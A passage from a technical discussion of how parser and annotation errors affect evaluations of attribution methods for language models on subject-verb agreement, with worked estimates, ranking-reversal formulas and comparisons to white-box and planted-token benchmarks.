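| Parse the sentence | *keys* is the subject of *are* | *keys* is the object of *closes*, and *cabinet* is the subject |
| Apply the rule | mark *keys* | mark *office*, the first subject in the sentence |
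| Find the model's token | the 1 goes to *keys* | the 1 goes to *the* |

A dependency parser links each word to another word, its head, and labels the link. A comma between *closes* and *the keys* helps the parser, because without it *the keys* looks like the object of *closes*. The parser also needs the acceptable version of the sentence. In BLiMP's unacceptable sentence *A sketch of lights don't appear*, the verb agrees with *lights*, so even a good parser might choose *lights* as the subject instead of *sketch*.

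Natural text brings further problems. Arras and colleagues warn that their Wikipedia sentences may contain misspellings and grammatical errors. The sentences are also all lowercase, so a tagger could mistake the name *will* in *the critics of will smith are* for the auxiliary verb in *will go*.

The last step is harder than it looks because spaCy and the language model split text differently. The GPT-2 tokens that Yin and Neubig list include *doesn* and *isn*, so GPT-2 splits *doesn't* after the *n*, while spaCy splits it before the *n*. If GPT-2 also splits a name near the start of the sentence, every later word has a different position number in the two token lists, and a program that copies positions without correcting them will mark the wrong token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* avoids the mismatch in contractions by changing *doesn't* to *does not* before parsing.

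To find what pronouns refer to, Yin and Neubig used NeuralCoref, a coreference tool from Hugging Face. It first applies rules to spaCy's output to find expressions that could refer to something, then uses a neural network to decide which of them refer to the same thing. Hugging Face notes that a larger spaCy model therefore improves the coreference results. If spaCy misses a noun phrase, NeuralCoref may never consider it as an antecedent.

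Even when a coreference link is correct, someone has to choose which tokens of the linked expression to mark. The tool links *themselves* to the whole expression *many teenagers*, not to the noun alone. An explanation gets credit for *many* if the program marks every token of the expression, but not if it marks only the head, *teenagers*.

### How often spaCy finds the subject

The main studies all used spaCy, but not the same version. Yin and Neubig cite version 2. According to spaCy's *Facts & Figures*, that version's large English model scores 91.9% for parsing on OntoNotes, a hand-annotated collection of English texts. Arras and colleagues used a newer, more accurate model built on a transformer. It assigns the right head to 95.3% of words, and both the right head and label to 93.9%.

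These averages cover every word in a sentence, including many that have nothing to do with agreement. Explosion, the company that develops spaCy, also publishes separate scores for each kind of link. The F-score combines the share of the links the parser proposed that are right with the share of the annotated links that the parser found.

| Link | Example | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | *these* to *keys* in *these keys* | 99.0 |
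| Subject to active verb | *keys* to *rust* in *the keys rust* | 98.0 |
| Subject to passive verb | *keys* to *kept* in *the keys are kept here* | 95.6 |
| Preposition to the word it modifies | *to* to *keys* in *the keys to the cabinet* | 92.4 |
| Second joined word to the first | *lock* to *key* in *the key and the lock* | 89.3 |
| Clause that serves as subject | *lies* to *is* in *that he lies is clear* | 89.1 |
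| Relative clause to noun | *built* to *cabinet* in *the cabinet that they built* | 88.9 |

Language tools rarely miss determiners, so the determiner-noun tests have the most reliable evidence. Ordinary subjects are the next most reliable, with the parser wrong about 1.9% of the words it labels as the subject of an active verb. At that rate, about 550 of Arras and colleagues' 28,786 cleaned sentences would have the wrong evidence token.

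The real number could be higher, because the average includes many easy cases such as *he says*. In Poerner and colleagues' sentences, the subject came directly before the verb about two thirds of the time. If the same is true of OntoNotes, and the parser makes no mistakes on those subjects, then all of its errors fall on the remaining third, where the error rate would be nearly 6%. This higher rate may be the better estimate for the Arras data, where every sentence has a noun between the subject and the verb. It would mean about 1,600 wrong evidence tokens.

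On the other hand, the parser has an advantage over the tested models because its input includes the verb. In *The keys to the cabinet are*, the form *are* is a strong hint that the subject is *keys* and not *cabinet*. GPT-2 has to predict the verb. Arras and colleagues don't give an error rate for their own sentences, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

### Long subjects and relative clauses

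Agreement tests favor sentences in which the subject is far from its verb, and these have long been difficult for parsers. *Inherent Dependency Displacement Bias of Transition-Based Algorithms* (2020) describes a 2011 comparison by McDonald and Nivre in which transition-based parsers did worse than another type on long links and on links close to the root, the top of the sentence's tree. Transition-based parsers, such as spaCy's, build their analysis through a series of small decisions, and one early mistake can cause others later.

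In *The keys to the cabinet that the carpenters built are missing*, the link from *keys* to *are* has both properties because it spans eight words and *are* is the root.

Newer parsers have reduced the problem. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) found much smaller differences between the two types than McDonald and Nivre had. The transition-based parser still had trouble with long links, but it did better on them with word representations from BERT or a similar model. The spaCy model that Arras and colleagues used has representations of this kind, but the older models in spaCy 2 don't.

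Long links are still a weak point. *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (2025) counted errors by distance in English and French. Most errors fell on links of one to five words because most links are that short, but the count rose again beyond 30 words. Error rates also increased with depth in the tree, which affects verbs inside nested clauses.

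Some parsing errors do not affect the evidence. If the parser attaches *that the carpenters built* to *keys* instead of *cabinet*, the parse is wrong about what the carpenters built, but *keys* is still the subject of *are*. The same mistake matters when the tested verb is inside the relative clause. In *the keys to the cabinet that is locked*, the verb is singular because the clause describes the cabinet. If the parser attaches the clause to *keys*, a rule that looks for the antecedent of *that* will mark *keys* instead of *cabinet*. spaCy scores only 88.9 on this kind of link.

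### The first subject in the sentence

The best-documented error of this sort came from how a parser's output was used, not from the parser itself. Ferrando and colleagues tested their explanation methods on natural sentences with attractors, and used spaCy to find the evidence. Their paper describes the right rule, which is to mark the head of the verb's subject. But according to Arras and colleagues, they actually marked the first subject in the sentence, whichever verb it belonged to.

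Even if a parser analyzes *When the office closes, the keys to the cabinet aren't available* correctly, a tool that uses its output can wrongly label *office* as the subject of *aren't*. An explanation then counts as a failure if it gives the highest score to *keys* and as a success if it gives it to *office*.

The mistake would be hard to notice on BLiMP because its agreement sentences are short and mostly have one clause, so the first subject is usually the only one. Natural sentences often have several clauses.

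Arras and colleagues describe the effect as huge. For ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, they report an MRR of 0.81, compared with about 0.60 in the earlier paper. On GPT-2 XL, the figures are 0.85 and about 0.65.

The wrong subjects may not account for the whole difference, because the two papers also selected and averaged their sentences differently. The 0.60 is an equally weighted average of the scores for sentences with one, two, three and four attractors, which are 0.64, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.57. Arras and colleagues pooled all their sentences, and sentences with one attractor are far more common in ordinary text than sentences with four. So 0.64 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.81.

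Arras and colleagues also scored only the sentences that the model got right, which for GPT-2 Small were 92% of the total. Ferrando and colleagues don't describe such a restriction. If ALTI-Logit had done no better than chance on the other 8%, including them would have lowered its score from 0.81 to about 0.77, which still leaves a gap of 0.13.

To produce the rest, the evidence would have to contain the wrong subject in about 30% of sentences. This rough estimate assumes that ALTI-Logit scores 0.77 when the evidence is right and 0.33, the random baseline for sentences with one attractor, when it is wrong. Wrong evidence in 30% of sentences would then give the average of 0.64. That 30% is many times the parser's own error rate on subjects.

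The distances in Ferrando and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In sentences with one attractor, the marked word was on average 8 tokens before the verb. In half of the GPT-2 sentences that Arras and colleagues used, the entire input is at most 8 tokens long, so the real subject must usually be closer to the verb than that. A subject from an earlier clause would increase the distance.

A parser's published accuracy doesn't limit the number of errors in a test, because it describes only the parser's output. A few lines of code that select a word from that output can introduce far more errors than the parser does. Reading the paper would not have revealed these errors, since the rule it states is correct. Someone had to inspect the marked sentences or the code to find them.

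### What cleaning removes

Arras and colleagues built their own dataset partly to correct this mistake. They started with 29,985 sentences that Yoav Goldberg had adapted from Linzen and colleagues' data to test BERT, then removed some of them in several steps.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verb forms are identical | 46 | 29,939 |
| The parser finds no nominal subject for the verb | 1,005 | 28,934 |
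| The tagger doesn't label the verb as present tense | 148 | 28,786 |
| Sentence doesn't suit BERT's tokenizer | 314 | 28,472 |
| Sentence doesn't suit GPT-2's tokenizer or reading order | 184 | 28,602 |
| Sentence doesn't suit Llama's tokenizer or reading order | 157 | 28,629 |

The last three rows are alternatives, each starting from 28,786, so the models were tested on nearly the same sentences. This makes comparisons between the models easier to interpret.

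The first step removes plain mistakes, since a test of *is* against *is* has no answer. The second is meant to remove ambiguous sentences, but spaCy labels the subjects of active and passive verbs differently, and Arras and colleagues accepted only the active label. Applied literally, this filter discards *The keys to the cabinet are kept upstairs*, which isn't ambiguous. It also discards sentences whose subject is a clause, as in *That he lost the keys is*. These clauses take a singular verb although no singular noun controls it, so it would be interesting to know which words a model uses there.

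The original data should contain only present-tense verbs, so the third step removes sentences in which the tagger was probably wrong. The parser or the language model may well make errors on the same sentences that the tagger gets wrong, so removing them reduces errors in the evidence but also makes the test easier.

None of these steps detects when the parser has chosen the wrong noun as the subject. If it chooses *cabinet* as the subject of *are*, it still labels *cabinet* as a nominal subject, and the verb still has a present-tense tag, so the filters keep the sentence. They find only sentences in which the software's output looks unusual, so they miss errors that look normal.

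The finished dataset is also unbalanced. The correct verb form is plural in 67% of its sentences (including a few with *I* or *you* as the subject), whereas 68% of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' full corpus are singular. Most items therefore have a plural subject followed by a singular attractor, as in *The keys to the cabinet*, and only a third have the reverse, as in *The key to the cabinets*. If the tested models treat singular as the default, as Pythia-1B seems to, an explanation method could do well on this dataset but less well on singular subjects, and a single average would hide the difference.

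Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the parser is "not 100% accurate". They believe its errors don't noticeably affect how the methods compare, but they didn't test this.

### A parser that resembles the model under test

Parsing errors may not be independent of the language model being explained when the parser is itself a language model, though we have treated them as independent so far. Arras and colleagues tested explanations of BERT against labels from a spaCy model, which Explosion built by training RoBERTa further on annotated sentences. RoBERTa is very similar to BERT. The two have almost the same architecture, and their developers trained both on Wikipedia, among other texts.

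A neural parser may make the same mistake as the language model. In Ding and Koehn's sentence about *fact* and *recovery*, the model seemed to use *recovery* instead of the subject, *fact*. If a parser also chose *recovery* as the subject, the explanation would appear to match the grammar and would pass the test, but only because both networks had made the same error.

When a language tool makes an error that the model doesn't share, a faithful explanation method gets a lower score, because the tool has marked a word that the model didn't use. Errors that the tool and the model share raise the method's score. A dataset can contain both kinds, and the average score doesn't show how much each contributes.

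How often this happens is an open question, though there are reasons to think it is rare. The parser learned from sentences that people annotated, and it sees the verb, which is blanked out for BERT. Shared errors also can't outnumber parsing errors, which probably occur in a few percent of the sentences. But the shared errors are likely to be concentrated in sentences that are hard for any network, where an explanation would be most useful.

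A better parser would make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In spaCy's published results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text, its parser chooses the right head for 95.1% of words, and a research system from 2019 reaches 97.4%. That system is also a neural network, though, so its remaining errors could still overlap with the tested model's. According to Explosion's *spacy v3*, users can build a spaCy parser on any pretrained transformer. A researcher could therefore build one on BERT and use it to mark evidence for testing BERT, which would make shared errors even more likely.

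### Which word is the head?

A parser's accuracy is its agreement with a set of annotations, and annotators follow a scheme that fixes one answer to questions on which linguists disagree. In OntoNotes, annotators grouped the words of each sentence into phrases, and Explosion used conversion rules from a project called ClearNLP to turn the phrases into dependency links between words. A program therefore partly produced the annotations behind the 98% for subjects.

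Other schemes would mark different words. Universal Dependencies, a project that aims to annotate all languages in the same way, differs from spaCy's English models in several places that affect agreement.

| Sentence | spaCy's English models | Another analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *The keys are rusty* | *keys* is the subject of *are* | Universal Dependencies links *keys* to *rusty* |
| *The key and the lock are rusty* | *key* is the head of the subject | the Prague treebank's scheme makes *and* the head |
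| *A number of keys are missing* | *number* is the head of the subject | some linguists treat *a number of* like *many*, so the head is *keys* |
| *the keys that are missing* | *that* is the subject of *are* | the number comes from *keys*, which *that* stands for |

The difference in the first row can break code that looks up the subject of *are*. Such code works with spaCy's English models but finds nothing after a switch to a parser trained on Universal Dependencies, in which *are* has no subject of its own. Auxiliary verbs cause similar trouble within spaCy. In *The keys are rusting*, spaCy links *keys* to *rusting*, so a program has to go from *are* to the main verb to find the subject.

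The other rows concern the evidence itself. In *The key and the lock are rusty*, the verb is plural because two singular nouns are joined. A rule that marks only *key* picks a word that would take *is* on its own. A model might well rely on *and*, and an explanation that identified *and* would fail under one scheme and pass under another. *A number of keys are* has the same problem, since *number* is singular in form but the verb is plural. In *the keys that are missing*, the marked word *that* has the same form in the singular and the plural, so it doesn't determine by itself whether the verb should be *is* or *are*.

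Schemes also differ in how they label constructions. For English, Universal Dependencies counts *the girl that was born today* as containing a relative clause, but not *the girl born today*, because *born* has no auxiliary verb there. A researcher who collects test sentences by searching for the relative clause label will find the first phrase and miss the second, although they mean the same.

These choices are all correct under the parser's scheme, but the word it marks can still give the model no information about number. The label "subject" was designed to describe sentence structure, and agreement tests use it to identify the word that determines the verb's form. In English the labeled subject is usually that word, but exceptions involving joined nouns, relative pronouns and phrases like *a number of* are common enough in natural text to matter.

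### Languages without the tools

All of these figures are for English, which has some of the best tools. Researchers have built minimal pairs for more than a hundred languages, but spaCy offers trained models for only 25. Yin and Neubig point out that most languages lack taggers, parsers and coreference tools. Ferrando and colleagues say their experiments don't carry over directly to other languages, partly because models and annotations are scarce.

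Other parsers cover more languages, but they aren't necessarily accurate enough. ÚFAL, a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, provides UDPipe, a set of parsers trained on the annotations of Universal Dependencies. According to ÚFAL's *UDPipe 2 Models*, it trains a parser wherever at least 1,000 words of annotated training text exist. That is perhaps 50 sentences, few of which will have a relative clause between a subject and its verb. ÚFAL also publishes scores for raw text, which the software has to split into words itself. These scores are more relevant to an agreement test because they include errors from splitting the text as well as from parsing it.

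A contrastive explanation requires only a language model, a target and a foil, so a researcher can compute one in a language that has no parser. But to check it against grammar, someone who knows the language would have to mark the deciding words by hand.

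## Can annotation errors change which explanation method looks best?

Annotation errors can change which method looks best, but only when two methods score about the same. Poerner et al. and Arras et al. both expected imperfect evidence to affect the scores but not which method scores highest, though neither group tested this.

### How wrong labels reverse a ranking

Let e be the share of sentences in which the software marked the wrong word. Let s be a method's average score on the correctly marked sentences and w its average score on the others, where it gets credit for ranking the wrong word highly. Then

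observed score = (1 − e)s + ew

If w is the same for every method, the errors multiply every difference by 1 − e. With e = 0.10, a lead of 0.050 shrinks to 0.045 and the order stays the same. But w can differ between methods:

| | s | w | Observed score if e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.740 |
| Method B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.762 |

Method A is better wherever the marked word is right, yet B appears to win by 0.022. The order flips as soon as e exceeds

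(s_A − s_B) / [(s_A − s_B) + (w_B − w_A)] = 0.02 / 0.42

or about 4.8%.

Annotation errors that fall on random words can't change which method looks best, but parsers' errors aren't random. Suppose the score is the share of sentences in which a method's top-ranked word is the one marked as the subject. A method that finds the true subject with probability s points to any particular other word with probability (1 − s)/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of words in the sentence. A better method is therefore slightly less likely to match a wrongly marked word, so its lead shrinks by slightly more than the error rate. If sentences have eight words and 10% of them have the wrong word marked, every lead shrinks by about 11% and the order of the methods doesn't change.

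### When one method gains from a parser's mistakes

Suppose a parser wrongly marks *cabinet* as the subject in *The keys to the cabinet are*, and method B tends to give recent words high scores. B then gets a better evaluation result because of a tendency unrelated to grammar.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured habits of this kind in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, to classify random strings of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas, with random labels. Such data contains nothing to learn, so over many strings a method should give its highest score to each position about equally often. They measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient averaged 0.45 over three kinds of string, while the other five methods averaged between 0.16 and 0.28.

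So position preferences exist and differ between methods, as the reversal requires, but their direction varies. In one example with ModernBERT, the gradient gave its highest score mostly to the start of the string. A parser that wrongly picks the last noun would not help that method, but it might benefit from code that marks the first subject in the sentence, as Ferrando and colleagues did by mistake.

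The preference was also slight when the text contained a real signal. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each expressed cause and effect, in every possible order, so that the strongest signal came first, second and last equally often. BERT classified these texts almost perfectly, and its explanations leaned only slightly towards the last sentence. Agreement tests are more like this task than like random punctuation, since the models usually get the verb right. On this evidence, position alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.40 in w.

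However, both of these models are classifiers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) studied next-word prediction and found that a gradient-based attribution gave extra weight to the latest and earliest words. Scrambling the words hardly changed this pattern (the correlation was above 0.99), so the study attributes it to the model's structure rather than the text. If the model relies more on recent words, every faithful method should show this. Their values of w would then rise together, which would barely change the ranking of the methods.

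Whether scores are signed could separate the methods more than position does. A contrastive method with signed scores should rank an attractor such as *cabinet* near the bottom, while gradient norm, which is unsigned, may rank it second, just below *keys*. If the parser has wrongly marked *cabinet* as the subject, gradient norm gets a reciprocal rank of 0.5, while the signed method gets as little as 0.125 on an input of eight tokens. The two methods can therefore differ by up to 0.375 even though both ranked the true subject first.

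### ALTI-Logit with the wrong subjects and the right ones

The mistake by Ferrando and colleagues lets us test the defense, because Arras and colleagues later ran three of the same methods with corrected subjects. The table compares MRR on the earlier paper's one-attractor sentences with MRR on the later paper's full dataset.

| Model and evidence | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
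|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, wrong subjects | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 Small, corrected | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL, wrong subjects | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 XL, corrected | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four rows, although the earlier evidence was probably wrong in about 30% of the sentences. The wrong subjects made ALTI-Logit look less impressive. Its lead over gradient norm in GPT-2 XL was 0.17 with the wrong subjects and 0.31 with the right ones, though part of that change may be because the two papers selected sentences differently.

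This supports the defense for large gaps but provides little evidence about small ones, such as the gap between erasure (0.39) and gradient norm (0.43) in GPT-2 Small with the wrong subjects. The two methods tie when there are two attractors instead of one. Arras and colleagues did not include erasure, so its place in the corrected ranking is unknown. The mistake also favored early words, so we can't learn from it what happens when a parser picks the noun nearest the verb.

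### How large a lead is safe?

If a share e of the sentences is labeled wrongly, the errors can change the difference between two methods' scores by at most 2e, whatever kind of errors they are. In the worst case, method B gets one point for a mislabeled sentence and method A gets zero, when the correct label would give B zero and A one. Correcting that label changes the difference by two points.

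If spaCy's published accuracy holds for the sentences of Arras and colleagues, between about 1.9% and 5.6% of the marked subjects are wrong. The limit is then between 0.04 and 0.11. The next table applies this limit to the best two methods for each model.

| Model | Best method | Second best | Lead in MRR | Above 0.04? | Above 0.11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Gradient | AttnLRP | 0.013 | no | no |
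| BERT large | AttnLRP | Gradient | 0.029 | no | no |
| GPT-2 Small | ALTI-Logit | LRP | 0.102 | yes | no |
| GPT-2 XL | ALTI-Logit | LRP | 0.098 | yes | no |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | 0.191 | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AttnLRP | LRP | 0.142 | yes | yes |

Annotation errors would not change the Llama results. Nor would they change the reversal in how ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP rank between the GPT-2 and Llama families, since the two methods differ by 0.17 to 0.21 on all four models. They very probably would not change which methods win on GPT-2 either, because LRP would have to gain and ALTI-Logit lose on nearly every mislabeled sentence.

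Annotation errors could change which method looks best on BERT. On BERT base, the gradient, which is unsigned, leads AttnLRP, which is signed, and wrong labels could distort this kind of comparison most. Suppose the parser's mistakes all fall on attractors, and that in inputs of 30 tokens the gradient ranks them second and AttnLRP ranks them last. The gap in w is then 0.47, and an error rate of 2.8% would be enough to produce the whole lead of 0.013. It's fairer to call the result a draw, since the other metrics don't favor the gradient either. The two methods tie when Arras and colleagues accept the subject anywhere in the top two, and AttnLRP is slightly ahead on the share of positive relevance.

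In their results, Poerner and colleagues already underline every method within five points of the best one. This convention suits such cases because readers see a leading group rather than a single winner.

### Evidence that doesn't come from a parser

The most obvious remedy for annotation errors is to use human-annotated treebanks and coreference datasets, as Ding and Koehn did for their newspaper sentences and longer passages.

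The hand-annotated sets are much smaller, since filtering left only 1,448 cases from the newspaper set and 586 from the passages. If a method passes 80% of the cases, the margin of error from chance alone is about 2 points for the newspaper set and 3 points for the passages. With 28,600 sentences, it would be half a point. Switching from parsed to hand-annotated text therefore reduces annotation errors but increases chance variation, which may not be worthwhile if the parser's error rate is 2%.

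Template sentences avoid both problems. The script that fills a template puts the subject in a known slot, so it can record the right answer for any number of sentences. Yin and Neubig ran a parser on BLiMP, but the scripts behind BLiMP could have supplied the subjects directly. Methods that favor recent words can also score poorly on templates. In the template set that Ding and Koehn call Syneval, always choosing the nearest noun passes only 14% of the cases in which the model predicts the right number, compared with 50% for the newspaper sentences.

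A ranking on templates may not hold for ordinary text. For the LSTM, integrated gradients scored higher than SmoothGrad on the newspaper sentences (0.82 to 0.78), but SmoothGrad scored higher on the templates (0.95 to 0.89). Neither set used a parser to identify the evidence, so the type of text can change which method ranks higher even when the labels are good.

### Checking a sample by hand

Anyone who wants to keep a large parsed dataset can measure its error rate. Suppose a researcher has the observed scores from the worked example, 0.740 for method A and 0.762 for method B. She checks 400 randomly chosen sentences and finds the wrong word marked in 40. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 13.3%.

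Rearranging the formula gives the score on correctly marked sentences:

s = (observed score − ew) / (1 − e)

If she knows only e, w could be anything from 0 to 1, and the ranges for s are too wide to tell the methods apart. But she has 40 wrongly marked sentences, so she can compute each method's w from them.

| What she knows | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed scores only | 0.740 | 0.762 |
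| e is 10%, w unknown | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| e is 10%, w is 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| e is between 7.4% and 13.3%, same w | 0.783 to 0.823 | 0.775 to 0.787 |

The ranges in the last row overlap slightly, but e has the same value for both methods, so the low ends should be compared with each other, and likewise the high ends. A leads by 0.008 at one end and by 0.036 at the other. The two methods tie at e = 5.5%, which is outside the interval. If she had checked only 100 sentences and found 10 errors, the interval would have started at about 5.5%, and the result would have been in doubt. The values of w are also estimates, and with only 40 sentences, they could easily be off by 0.1.

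Wrongly marked sentences are probably harder than average, so s describes only the easier part of the data. To estimate the score for the whole dataset, she can rescore both methods on the 40 sentences against the right word. If t is a method's new score, its corrected total is (1 − e)s + et.

She can also save effort by reading only the sentences where the two methods give their highest scores to different words. When the top-scoring word is the same for both, they get the same result in the pointing game whichever word is marked, so an annotation error can't affect the comparison. Her sample then no longer gives the error rate of the whole dataset, but it does show which method the errors favor.

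Checking 400 sentences at half a minute each takes a little over three hours. The person checking also needs a rule for sentences like *A number of keys are missing*, where linguists disagree about the head.

### Filters that software can apply

Running a second parser takes less work than reading the sentences. If two parsers that follow the same annotation scheme choose different subjects in 6% of the sentences, at least one is wrong in each of those sentences, so their average error rate is at least 3%. Keeping only the sentences where the parsers agree removes many errors.

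This filter misses only the errors that both parsers make, and these are likely to involve the most plausible wrong noun, often the one nearest the verb. The filter therefore lowers e but may widen the gap in w. It also removes difficult sentences, including the long ones on which explanation methods differ most.

Another check is whether the subject and verb agree in number. If the parser marks *cabinet* as the subject in *The keys to the cabinet are*, a program can use the part-of-speech tags to flag the singular noun paired with a plural verb. Some flagged annotations will be correct, as in *The key and the lock are rusty*, so a person should review them before deleting anything. This check targets the mistake that could distort a ranking most, but it misses a wrong noun that has the right number.

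### Models whose reasons are known

All of these remedies improve the labels. Another approach is to use a model for which the researcher already knows what determines the predictions. Arras and colleagues suggest this as a complement to their own test.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small LSTMs by hand. In one task, the network reads a string of the letters a to d and reports whether it contains certain pairs in order, such as an a with a b anywhere after it. In *aacb*, the a's and the b matter and the c doesn't. Hao built two networks that give the same answer on every string. One counts letters and pairs. The other imitates a finite-state machine, which remembers only its current state and the latest letter.

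He then kept deleting the highest-scored letter until no such pair was left. The table shows how much of the string he had to delete on average, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| LRP | 64% | 96% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 96% |
| Gradient (summed) | 98% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
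| Best possible | 43% | 43% |

Integrated gradients was the best method on one network and no better than chance on the other. On the state-machine network, three of the methods gave a score only to the last letter. These results involve no labeling errors, so the way a network computes its answer can change the ranking by itself.

People can know exactly how a network works and still disagree about the right scores. In *aacb*, deleting one *a* leaves the other, so the counting network's answer stays the same and occlusion gives both *a*'s a score of zero. Hao, however, counts both as relevant. The networks' inputs are also very different from English, and their hand-set weights are extreme enough to push some gradients to zero.

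In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used text closer to ordinary writing. They added invented tokens to copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and labelled each copy according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token always means "positive" and another "negative". In harder versions, the label depends on two tokens together or on their order. They then trained BERT and an LSTM on a mix of original and altered texts.

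Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original texts were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the test texts revealed the answer. The planted tokens are therefore known evidence, and no parser had to find them.

We can check the agreement tests against their results because two of the methods appear in both. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top.

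| Model | Method | Agreement test | Precision on planted tokens (nine datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.72 (MRR) | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.32 (MRR) | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 63% (hits) | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 73% (hits) | 0.35 to 1.00 |

On BERT, gradient norm is far better than gradient × input in both kinds of test. On the LSTM, gradient × input is better in the agreement test and on seven of the nine planted datasets, with one tie. Labeling errors are therefore unlikely to explain these two rankings.

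Bastings and colleagues also found that a small choice within one method can matter more than the choice between methods. On BERT, averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking their norm cut the precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative entries cancel. Hao summed the entries, which also lets them cancel, so his poor result for the gradient may not apply to gradient norm.

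Planted tokens also have limitations. Each result comes from a single training run, the tasks have only two possible answers, and an invented token that always predicts the correct answer is a much cleaner signal than a plural noun. A researcher could bring the method closer to subject-verb agreement by adding to a language model's training text sentences in which an invented word alone determines whether the verb is singular or plural.
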